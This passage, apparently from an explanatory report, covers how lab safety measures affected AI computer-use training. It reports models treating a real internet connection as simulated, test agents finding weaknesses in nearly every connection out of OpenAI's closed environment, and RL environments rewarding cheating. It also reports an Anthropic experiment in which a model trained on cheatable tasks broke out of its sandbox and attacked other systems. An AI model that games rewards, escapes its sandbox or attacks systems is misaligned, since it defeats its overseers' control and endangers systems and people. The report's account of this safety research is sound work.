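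The opposite mistake, treating a real environment as simulated, may be more dangerous. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that its environment was simulated or had no internet access, when it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary finding was that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection as consistent with a simulation. A model that practices only on imitation sites might be more likely to make this mistake with a real shop or government form, though nobody has published a test of this.

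To measure how well practice on copies of websites carries over to real ones, a lab has to test the agent on real websites at some point. Restrictions on evaluation make this harder because the lab can no longer run thousands of live tests automatically. It can still test under close supervision or learn from customers after release. OpenAI's phrase "most evaluation" suggests that it recognises some tests still need the real internet.

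Keeping a training environment closed also takes work. OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its test agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Physically disconnecting the data centres would cost even more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

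### Faulty practice tasks

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the RL environments it used in its main training runs because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It rebuilt the system that ran the environments and reviewed the tasks again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn without doing the work.

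To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment used a much higher concentration of faulty environments than ordinary training would, so it shows a possible danger but doesn't measure the danger from ordinary training.

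Computer-use tasks may need especially careful checking, because few come with ready-made tests and AI judges sometimes reward failed attempts. If labs now treat a faulty scoring program as a safety problem, they have to put more work into each new task before training on it. Anthropic did not report how many of the environments it flagged involved computer use.

### Whether safety slowed computer-use training

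No lab appears to have said publicly that it slowed computer-use training in particular for safety reasons. OpenAI's statements about delays cover frontier research as a whole, and Anthropic's cover unnamed groups of environments. But computer use is now part of both companies' general models, so a pause in RL on those models would ordinarily interrupt computer-use training too.

If OpenAI had been training computer use throughout, its two pauses would have delayed that training by about 25 days. The real delay could have been longer, because this estimate excludes work that restarted late and the large run that stayed on hold. It also excludes any benefit from better environments.

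Releases have slowed as well. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. Withholding a general model also delays its computer-use improvements for customers, even if the reason is unrelated to computer use.

These limits came too late to explain why computer use lagged behind coding in mid-2025.
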